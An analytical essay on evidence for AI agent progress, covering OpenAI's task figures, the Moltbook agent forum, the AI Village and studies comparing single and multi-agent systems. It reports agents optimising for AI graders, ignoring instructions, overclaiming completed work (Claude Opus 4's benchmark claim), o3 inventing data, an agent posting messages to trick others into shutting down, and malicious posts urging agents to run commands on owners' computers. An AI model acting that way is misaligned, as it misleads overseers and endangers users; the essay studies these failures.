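An AI grader can miss faults that a researcher would find later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. The comparison would suffer more if agents were getting better at pleasing graders, because newer agents would then look better than they are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2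 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His evidence is opinion and user reports about a model released to the public after OpenAI's figures end, so it gives a reason to check the grading but doesn't prove that the rise is false.

OpenAI is also reporting on its own products, so it has an interest in the result, although a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to publish a 25% success rate. The simplest check would be for outsiders to regrade a sample of tasks, but they can't because OpenAI's raw records are private.

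Anthropic's internal figures also suggest improvement, but they measure something different from OpenAI's count. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. An agent could lead a task by this definition and still need a correction that would disqualify it from OpenAI's count.

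### Why Naam saw little progress

Ramez Naam read OpenAI's figures for January to July as nearly flat, but OpenAI said success rates had generally increased over those months. For tasks of two to eight hours, the later figures make a flat reading hard to defend unless changes in the work or the grading explain nearly all of the rise.

Naam's November argument is stronger because it concerns the 80% horizon, whose slow growth is compatible with the rise in success on longer tasks. An agent's success rate on three-hour tasks can rise from about a quarter to nearly a half while it still fails too often on half-hour tasks to reach 80%. The reliability study points to a similar pattern, in which agents solve more tasks but remain inconsistent on the ones they can solve.

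Some failures aren't the agents' fault. Naam's adjustment accounts for broken tools as well as unclear or impossible requests. More reliable tools would therefore raise success rates at work without a better model, just as a better harness does in a test.

### Research with nobody stepping in

In a small experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and almost no human help. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and no access to the original results. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

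The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. The agents requested AI reviews of their own drafts, which identified many of the faults that the experts later found, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the paper's length limit, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

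Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a supervisor would normally correct failures like these in a short conversation, such as by telling the agent to return to a promising idea. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents often need such corrections on longer tasks, though even a completed six-hour coding task is much narrower than a research paper.

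### Long requests are not long successes

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request by May 2026 for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for work that would take more than an hour and 25.6% for more than eight hours. The eight-hour share had grown fastest since December, from a low base.

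These figures count requests, not results, so a user who asks for eight hours of work and throws it away counts as much as one who uses it. A growing share of long requests shows that people trust agents with more work, or at least think them worth a try. They may have learned from experience that long requests succeed, or they may have read that other people make them.

Counting users who did something "at least once" also exaggerates how common it is, for the same reason that pass@k exceeds the success rate of a single try. If a user makes 60 requests and 2% of them are for more than an hour of work, the chance of at least one such request is 70%. If one in 200 is for more than eight hours of work, the chance of at least one of those is 26%. Heavier use can therefore raise the figures even if the mix of requests stays the same.

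The lengths are also rough. A language model estimated them from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional, not exact. The sample was a random 0.1% of individual users. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that it included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries.

Spending and running time have the same limitation, since both increase even when an agent makes no progress. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as long as before.

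OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that the staff find agents very useful despite the failures. A researcher who can start four agents and keep whichever result works needs only one of them to succeed. Pass@4 measures the chance of that, and it can be high even when no single agent is dependable.

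## Agents on a social network of their own

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that opened in the last days of January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people may only watch. Readers could pick the best from many agents' output, like a researcher who runs four coding agents at once, but hardly any of that output had to work. The founder, Matt Schlicht, has said that his own AI assistant wrote all the site's code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

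### How an agent joins and posts

Schlicht's site is meant for agents that run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source harness that stays active on its owner's computer. OpenClaw connects a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to messaging apps, files and other tools.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs the site's instruction file, the agent registers with a single request to the server, and the owner confirms by email and with a post on X. The file also tells the agent to add Moltbook to its scheduled check-ins, which OpenClaw calls heartbeats. At each check-in, a timer starts the agent, which downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next check-in. Check-ins were a few hours apart at first, but Moltbook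 cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February.

People shape what an agent posts before it starts posting. The owner's settings files describe the agent's personality, posting habits and memory, an arrangement that 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls "delegated agency". Moltbook's own file also suggested topics, such as asking for advice on a tricky problem.

Some of what impressed onlookers comes from this set-up. The timer brings agents back to the forum day after day, which makes them look persistent, but it would do the same for a much weaker model. Posting is also mechanically simple. Operator had to find the right button in a screenshot of a web page, whereas a Moltbook agent sends a title and some text straight to the server.

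### The first days and what came after

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th, when the site became famous.

Scott Alexander collected his favourite posts in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. The most upvoted post at the time described an ordinary coding job done well. The runner-up, in Chinese, was an agent's complaint about how a harness compresses an agent's record when it grows too long. The agent had forgotten about its first account and registered a second.

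Another agent founded the Church of Molt, whose members call themselves Crustafarians and revere a lobster-like Claw. The first 64 agents to join became prophets and could add verses to its scripture. One of the church's five tenets is that the heartbeat is a prayer, according to Afisha Daily's Russian article *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a 24-hour strike on 1 March, in which agents would switch to open-source models. Two other agents offered to join.

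Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called the site one of the most "incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen (a takeoff is a sudden, runaway improvement in AI). Soon afterwards he called it "a dumpster fire". Simon Willison called the content "complete slop" and thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. TechRadar reports these reactions and cites a CNBC report that a person appeared to direct each interaction. That cannot be true of the whole site, because Holtz counted about 57,600 comments on 30 January alone and scheduled check-ins run without anyone typing.

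Within days, security researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could take over any agent. The site went offline for a time and reset every agent's access key. On 10 March, Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder joined Meta's AI research division. At the time, Moltbook claimed about 2 million posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses more than 4 million posts in a version revised in October, so agents apparently kept posting after the sale.

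### How many people stood behind the accounts

Moltbook claimed 2.8 million registered agents at the time of the sale, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 active ones in the larger and probably later collection. Registration figures are easy to inflate. According to Afisha Daily, the security researcher Gal Nagli says he used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that agent profiles collected up to 9 March were linked to 106,916 owner accounts on X, only eight of which had more than one agent.

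Both counts may be right, because they cover different agents. Wiz counted every registration at the end of January, including accounts that a script had created and nobody used. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted owners who had linked an X account, most of whom did so after the site became famous. But one person can open several X accounts, and about 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. The number of people was therefore probably in the tens of thousands, and nobody knows it more exactly.

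Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator with a script.

### Alexander's argument

In two essays, Alexander explains most of what he saw without assuming a large gain in ability. Reddit is a main source of training text for language models, so a model should be unusually good at sounding like a Reddit user. He points out that r/subredditsimulator, an older forum of imitation Reddit posts, had shown this long before. He thought Moltbook was new in that the agents were playing themselves, drawing on the jobs they did for their owners.

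The owners' prompts explain more of the agents' behavior. An agent that starts a religion because its owner told it to is just following an instruction. Alexander looked for people or agents willing to describe their prompts and found four. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He acknowledges that four is a small number and that people with more embarrassing prompts may have kept quiet.

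He then compares the many abandoned projects with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which he gives as four hours. In four hours, a person could think up a religion and write its manifesto, but not build and lead a following. Holtz's data show the same pattern. Agents had created 4,532 communities by the morning of 31 January, but only 486 contained a post. Most were less than a day old, so some would have filled up later. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median community with any posts had only two after 40 days.

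The explanation for this pattern is less clear. A time horizon does not limit how long an agent can pursue something. An agent could lead a religion for weeks without ever working for four hours at a stretch, if it found good notes at each check-in and carried on from there. Whether it finds them depends partly on the harness. Persistence also depends on the owner, because an agent cannot continue once its owner has switched it off. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had gone silent at least two days before the 40 days were up, many of them probably because their owners had lost interest.

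Alexander judges whether any of this was real by its causes and effects. If an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, he asks whether it really works on one and whether it complains more when the work goes badly. If an agent's religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, he asks whether it stops using them in its ordinary job. By this standard, a complaint about lost memories becomes real if agents respond by building a memory program that people use.

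Most posts failed the test. One agent thanked another for a new way of working and wrote that it "used to spend weeks" debating designs, although no such agent had existed for more than a few weeks. The planned strike, in which the strikers would change models for a day, would have been a real effect. Posting fell by about half around 1 March, but the strike plan didn't involve posting less, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to new instructions from Moltbook.

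The test does not measure ability, however. 10a Labs examined 228,684 posts and classed 3,378 of them as malicious, including posts that urged agents to install untrusted software or run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that obeyed such a post could do serious damage in a single step. Its activity would be real by Alexander's standard but would not be evidence that it could carry out a long task.

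After four days of Moltbook, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten judged it "not too real yet". Crustafarianism was one of a few projects that had kept going and attracted dozens of followers or more. Alexander guessed that these exceptions came from a person's guidance, a prompt telling the agent to keep working on the same thing, or unusual software that kept one idea permanently in the model's context.

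Some owners dispute this. rk, who owns the agent behind Crustafarianism, says the religion arose "while I slept" and organised itself. Another owner, Waldemar, says that after he told his agent to save the environment, it began of its own accord to post messages meant to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Alexander doubts both accounts but admits he has no conclusive evidence. Only a full log of the prompts and check-ins could settle the matter.

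He also expected the conclusion to become outdated, since time horizons were doubling about every five months. If short horizons are the problem, better models will eventually run lasting projects. If the problem is poor notes between check-ins, a better harness could solve it sooner, but neither better models nor a better harness will help if owners get bored.

### Twenty-four posts or one errand

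An agent can be active for days without doing a long task. Suppose it checks in every four hours for four days and writes one post each time. If 90% of its attempts succeed, it leaves about 22 good posts and two bad ones, and anyone who looks at its profile will see an agent that has worked for four days.

Suppose the same agent has an errand of 24 steps, each of which has to be right. If the steps are independent and it can't correct mistakes, its chance of finishing is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

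| Success on each step | Good posts out of 24 | Chance of finishing a 24-step errand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0.000006% |
| 90% | 22 | 8% |
| 97% | 23 | 48% |
| 99% | 24 | 79% |

Agents that differ enormously on errands therefore look almost the same on a forum. Going from 90% to 99% adds two good posts, which no reader would notice, but makes the agent about ten times as likely to finish the errand. Even an agent that fails half the time would look active and occasionally clever.

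It is also unclear what would count as a bad post on a forum, and other agents rarely object. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of the votes on posts, compared with 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit.

Readers outside the site also saw a selection of posts. If one post in a thousand is remarkable, 100,000 posts include about a hundred remarkable ones, enough to fill several articles with screenshots. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

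### Thousands of agents, few conversations

Agents might still have done something longer together by answering each other and building on the replies. Several studies tested for this by measuring reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways. A link is reciprocal if each agent has commented on something by the other.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for about a month. The other studies in the table cover different periods.

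| Study | Period | Reciprocity | Posts with no comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| Li | First two weeks | 1.1% | – |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 2.9% | 65.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 3.3% | 59.6% |

Li compares the 1.1% with 20% to 30% in human social networks and concludes that reciprocity among agents was 23 times lower. That factor depends heavily on the data. Holtz's figure is almost within the same human range, although he compares it with a higher range of 30% to 70%. He also counted replies to comments, while Li counted only comments on posts. The site had only about 6,000 active agents in its first few days, so any two of them were more likely to meet again. The later studies all found that mutual replies became rare once the site had grown.

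Even in the early days, conversations were short. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that no thread went deeper than five levels. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16% of the total. The median first comment arrived 24 seconds after the post, but a language model can read and answer a post in seconds, so speed alone doesn't show carelessness. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to look for argumentative connections between messages and the ones they answered, and found none for 65% of the messages examined. The classifier was trained on human debates, so it may have missed some connections.

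The site's large-scale patterns looked more like those of a human site. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few agents and posts attracted most of the activity and that attention to a post faded over time. Holtz had warned that such patterns are poor evidence of social life, because they also arise in many networks where nobody is socialising.

Agents also didn't stick to their declared interests. Feng and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each agent's writing was to its description of itself. They set a threshold that only 5% of random pairings of descriptions and texts would pass. Only 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments passed, so an agent's posts matched its own description barely better than another agent's. The average match also fell over an agent's first week. Vague descriptions may be part of the reason. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents described themselves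 in terms of AI or technology, which predicts little about what they will write.

*MoltNet* also reports that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post, and interprets this as a response to reward. A simpler explanation may be that posts attracted more attention when the site was small, so an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early, before most of its others.

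The same study offers the best evidence that agents noticed what was going on around them. On 9 February, 96% of all posts were machine-readable messages for creating a crypto token called mbc-20. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in unrelated communities that discussed these messages, 305 of which complained about them. Writing a complaint takes one check-in, but clearing up the spam would have required agents to agree on a rule and enforce it for days. Alexander had already seen them fail to do that with earlier spammers.

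### When Moltbook changed the instructions

Because agents repeatedly download their checklist, Moltbook can change how they all behave by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, found six changes and compared activity before and after each. They conclude that firm limits changed behaviour immediately, while gentle advice had no effect until it became a step in the checklist.

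The largest change came after 8 February, when new agents were limited to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average number of actions on the first day fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. Posts hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per agent to fewer than one. A limit of 20 would have that effect only if a few agents had been writing almost all the comments. The token flood began at the same time, and the number of new agents nearly tripled. If many of these agents existed only to post token messages, they would have lowered the average even without the new limits.

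A similar problem affects the ban on crypto promotion, which began in the main community on 14 February. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so posts on other subjects must have fallen by about 79%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the ban.

These comparisons have no control group, and activity on the site rose and fell sharply for many reasons, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable. The checklist almost certainly matters, though, since agents fetch it in order to follow it.

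Over the 40 days, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. But until about 1 March, the agents' checklist didn't tell them to look for replies, so those that didn't look were doing as instructed. The new version made answering replies the top priority. In the few remaining days of data, authors took part in 12.7% of their threads, compared with 13.1% before. If agents had only needed an instruction to follow through, the share should have started to rise, though a few days may be too short to see it.

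### Telling agents from people

Li tried to work out which agents acted alone from the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person tells to post will do so irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Li classed an agent as autonomous if the result was below 0.5 and as influenced by a person if it was above 1.0.

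| Li's class | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents that posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Influenced by a person | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The finding that most agents were under human influence thus rests on fewer than a tenth of those that posted. The classes themselves are also doubtful, because an agent on a timer doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts at random on a share q of its check-ins, the coefficient of variation is

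√(1 − q)

An agent that posts at half of its check-ins scores 0.71, which Li would call unclear. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous.

Moltbook changed its check-in schedule on 5 February, during the period Li's data cover (27 January to 10 February), and this could put an agent in the human class. Suppose an agent posts at every check-in, every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for two days. Its coefficient would be 1.24, even though no human intervened.

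Irregular timing can also come from ordinary scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found that 99 had irregular rhythms. Yet these agents typically acted less than four minutes apart, and the busiest had a median of 0.012 seconds between actions, which no person could produce. The study included comments, which Li left out, so the results aren't directly comparable. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute, with neither an agent deciding what to write nor a person typing.

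Conversely, posting at regular intervals does not show that an agent came up with the ideas itself. An owner can tell an agent to preach a certain religion at every check-in, and it will do so on schedule.

Li checks the method mainly against the outage after the security breach, when every agent lost its access key and its owner had to log it in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows only that the owners of those agents were quick to reconnect them. Li takes it as confirmation that people were directing the agents, but an attentive owner may still let an agent write its own posts. Elsewhere Li writes that the agents on timers came back before the people did, which contradicts the main result.

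The dates are uncertain as well. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper's methods are about 68 hours apart. The four accounts that later flooded the site also posted 101 comments on 2 February, when the site should have been offline by either measure.

Li also traced six famous themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the first agent that posted about each. Only four of the six originators had posted often enough to classify, and none of those four was in the autonomous class. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51% of the time, so chance could easily explain this result. Li also treats the absurd humour of the Crustafarian announcement as a sign of human writing, but language models easily write such things when asked, and sometimes do so unprompted.

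All six themes became less common after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell the most, from 0.43% to 0.06%. Owners may have stopped prompting their agents, but it's also possible that the joke had worn off or that newcomers posted about other things.

Better reasons to suspect human influence in the famous posts include the open database, the faked screenshots and the prompts that people admitted to. Together they make it likely that people prompted much of what made the news. They don't show what share of ordinary posts people influenced, and Li's 54.8% is not a good estimate of that share.

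### What agents managed without help

In the most direct check, Alexander asked his own agent to take part in Moltbook, and its comments resembled the other comments there. So once an owner has set up the software, an agent can run on a schedule, read a feed and write a fluent comment about something in it. It can also create a community with one more request to the server.

The longest piece of unaided work that Alexander found believable was a small paid job. One agent offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency each to review its owner's product and post about it. A few took up the offer, and at least one appears to have collected the money. This job is more like Operator's errands than a manifesto is, because it has several steps and a clear outcome, which is whether the payment arrives. Alexander could not verify that the agents had done it without human help.

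He was less impressed by the many websites that appeared around Moltbook, such as a job market and an online shop for agents. He suspected that humans were involved in every project, and some had no customers. One agent tried to set up a market where agents could hire people for small tasks such as solving CAPTCHAs, but nobody joined.

Models from before 2026 could already produce much of the social behaviour. In a 2023 experiment that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, agents in a small simulated town (25 of them, according to Li) organised social events, formed relationships and coordinated plans. Moltbook agents mostly did not build a society, but their environment made it harder. The researchers had given the agents in the town goals, memories and a social context, while Moltbook agents had a checklist and whatever their owners had written.

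To find out how much the newer models contributed, someone would have to run older and newer models on the same forum with the same instructions and prompts. Moltbook's public records cannot replace that experiment because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profiles.

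## Groups of agents with goals that can be checked

The AI Village is a better place than Moltbook to see what newer models add. On Moltbook the owners, prompts and models all varied, and few posts had a result anyone could check. The charity AI Digest has run the Village every weekday since the start of April 2025, with older and newer models working side by side on goals whose results people can count, such as money raised or guests at a party.

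### Sixteen goals in nine months

Each agent in the village has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and access to a shared group chat. It sees its screen through screenshots, as Operator did. After about every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write notes for itself, and the agent then starts afresh with those notes. Work lasting several weeks depends on them. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent sometimes stops including its Twitter account in its notes and never tweets again.

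Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals from April to December 2025. These are some of the goals with a clear outcome.

| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 23 guests in a San Francisco park |
| Sell merchandise | About $200, with Claude Opus 4 making the most profit ($126) |
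| Run an experiment on human volunteers | 39 of the 126 participants needed, and no control condition |
| Reduce global poverty | A website for checking benefits, and no replies from more than 50 charities |
| Write a blog | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one |

Most of these results fall well short of the goal, but achieving them required agents to deal with real people and websites for days or weeks. The results are also more trustworthy than the agents' own reports. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests in a benchmark the agents had designed, but Tekofsky found it had done only a fraction of them. Another Claude model repeated the claim as fact in a summary on AI Digest's timeline, so other details that come only from the timeline may also be unreliable.

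### Older and newer models side by side

Tekofsky describes the winter models as markedly better than the spring ones. OpenAI's o3 often dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets and invented a phone and a budget it didn't have, but GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks treating its misclicks as a sign that it was trapped and published a plea for help, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks.

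These contrasts are partly due to how long each model spent in the village. o3 was there for months, while GPT-5.2 came out only in December and had far less time to fail. The newer models also failed in strange ways. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro had to empty its inbox, it archived every email at once.

A better comparison is between Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, because both worked on the same goals in the same period with nearly the same harness. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament, while Sonnet 3.7 played 8. Opus also made 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with Sonnet's 8. Tekofsky attributes the faster pace to Opus acting more reliably and effectively.

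Roughly doubling the pace is a real gain, but these counts don't measure quality. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. Opus is also Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so some of the difference may come from size rather than nine months of progress.

Comparing the whole village in spring with the whole village in winter is harder, because its conditions kept changing.

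| | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Hours per day | 2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| People in the chat | Yes, at first | No | No |
| Typical goals | Fundraising, an event, merchandise | Games, debates, an experiment | Poverty, blogs, chess |

Viewers in the chat helped the early agents when they got stuck, but also sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Tekofsky writes that the organisers closed the chat to viewers during the merchandise contest, which ended in mid-July, while Binksmith says that viewers could post until August. The later agents worked more steadily without this help, which makes their improvement more convincing. But longer hours and more agents increase the amount of work done even if no agent is any better.

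The organisers also removed agents that did badly. They retired Grok 4 because it couldn't use the tools, and o3 because it kept spreading false information. Removing the weakest agents improves a group's average performance and stops them from disrupting the others.

Only one copy of most models took part, and each kept its memories from one goal to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted repeated faults in its computer's interface, so it came to expect that its next misclick would be one too. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same. The harness matters less than one might expect, at least for a newer model. Binksmith reports that a second copy of Opus 4.5, which ran for four months in a harness based on Claude Code, seemed about as competent as the first.

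### The same goals a year later

In 2026 the organisers repeated two of the goals with newer models, and both results were worse. The agents raised $510 for charity, about a quarter of the 2025 amount, and 15 people came to their event, down from 23.

AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) argues that agents had not become worse fundraisers. Most donations in 2025 came from people who were watching, and the novelty had since worn off. Viewers could also no longer encourage or help the agents in the chat. The agents had just spent a week talking to agents outside the village, and then promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs, which had no money to give. On a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents also produced several websites and a promotional video, which the post describes as more impressive than the previous year's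 work.

That defence is reasonable, but it also means that the newer agents chose their audience badly. A capable fundraiser would have noticed that comments on an agents' blog were raising no money. The result fits a wider pattern in which agents do individual tasks well but are slower to recognise that the whole plan isn't working.

For the event in June, the agents had a professional organiser for a week and a budget of $1,000. They had six days, while the 2025 agents spent 33 days on their story and its celebration. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), which includes a machine-written account, says that more than 70 people signed up. On the night, Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was rewriting its memory, and Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice. Three agents each confidently mistook a coat hanger for a different object.

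Working together did help with the preparations. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day, reviewed the materials from the point of view of an imaginary shy guest and found several faults, which the agents fixed the same day. Work on an earlier goal, in January, had gone less smoothly. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, the agents spent three days repairing a game, and each of their four rounds of fixes introduced new bugs.

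### How a group spreads mistakes and good ideas

The mistake that wasted the most time in 2025 began during the first event. o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated the data as real. It told the other agents about a nonexistent contact list of 93 people, and they agreed with it. Each agent lost at least eight of the 48 hours they spent on the event, or four working days at two hours a day.

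A group can catch such mistakes more reliably than a single agent if its members check claims independently. If three agents each had an even chance of spotting the false list and checked it independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But if two of them simply went along with the third, the group would miss it half the time, just as a single agent would. Agents that tend to agree with one another therefore lose most of the benefit of working in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about its computer spread in a similar way and led other agents to doubt their own computers.

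Good ideas also spread. In the contest to complete as many games as possible in a week, agents announced which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone, which undermined the contest. When the organisers repeated it without a group chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they had found first. This comparison is the village's clearest evidence that agents benefit from each other.

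Tekofsky also mentions a few experiments in which one agent pursued a village goal alone. It was typically about as effective as the whole village and used a fraction of the computing power. She gives no figures, so this is only a rough finding, but it suggests that using ten agents instead of one often added little.

### One agent against several on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with one agent or with a group. They organised the groups in four ways:

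- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their results together without checking them.
- In a centralised group, one agent assigns the work and combines the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator as well as some direct discussion.

Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer steps than a lone agent. The table gives average success rates. Three of the lowest scores are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentage changes in the paper.

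| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Only financial analysis gained a lot. Its questions divide naturally, so one agent can study regulatory news, another company filings and a third operations, and a coordinator combines the findings. Crafting lost the most. A lone agent makes a stone wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.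 The group used up its limited steps on discussion.

The effects are large. By the formula from educational testing, the best group scored 1.2 points of ability higher than a lone agent on financial analysis, nearly as much as the 1.4-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.2 on travel planning. On crafting, the best group scored 0.9 points lower than a lone agent. Anyone who compares an old agent working alone with a new group could mistake good organisation for a year of progress, or miss real progress because the group is badly organised. The small differences in the table mean much less, because the best of four arrangements will often look slightly better by luck, and two of the tests used only 20 tasks.

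Kim and colleagues estimate that using a group of agents tends to lower performance once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room to improve and the overhead of coordination remains. This rule is loose, and decentralised groups were an exception on the office tasks, where they did slightly better than a lone agent. But if it roughly holds, better models will make groups less useful on any fixed set of tasks.

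The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Groups failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a lone agent.

### Paying for more tries

A group of agents can use more computing than a lone agent even when both have the same limit on steps. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a lone agent for the same performance. So when a group gets more right answers, some of its success may come from the extra computing.

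Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies, many of which compared a group of agents with a single answer from one model. A fairer comparison is with the most common of several answers from the same model, because this also uses extra computing but involves no discussion. Of 123 comparisons in which a group beat the single answer, 53 showed no advantage over the most common answer.

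In one of the nine studies, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five copies' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.5% after the copies debated the question, so the improvement over a single answer came from the extra answers, not the debate.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave a single model and several kinds of group the same budget of thinking tokens. The questions required combining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a company's founder. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% correct, and debating models, the best kind of group, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate was ahead, 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the budget was too small for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single model was best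 or statistically tied for best.

Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the lone model can see, and M the messages that members of a group pass on. Since the members write M from C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a message leaves out a fact, its reader cannot recover that fact from the message. A perfect reader of C can therefore never do worse than a perfect reader of M.

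Real models aren't perfect readers, so a lone agent may overlook a detail in a very long or cluttered record, and a short, accurate note from another agent could then improve its answer. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents start with different information, as when each can open only its own files. They must then communicate to combine their information, and this helps only if they do it well. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that divided the evidence among the agents, debating agents scored lower than random guessing among the four options would.

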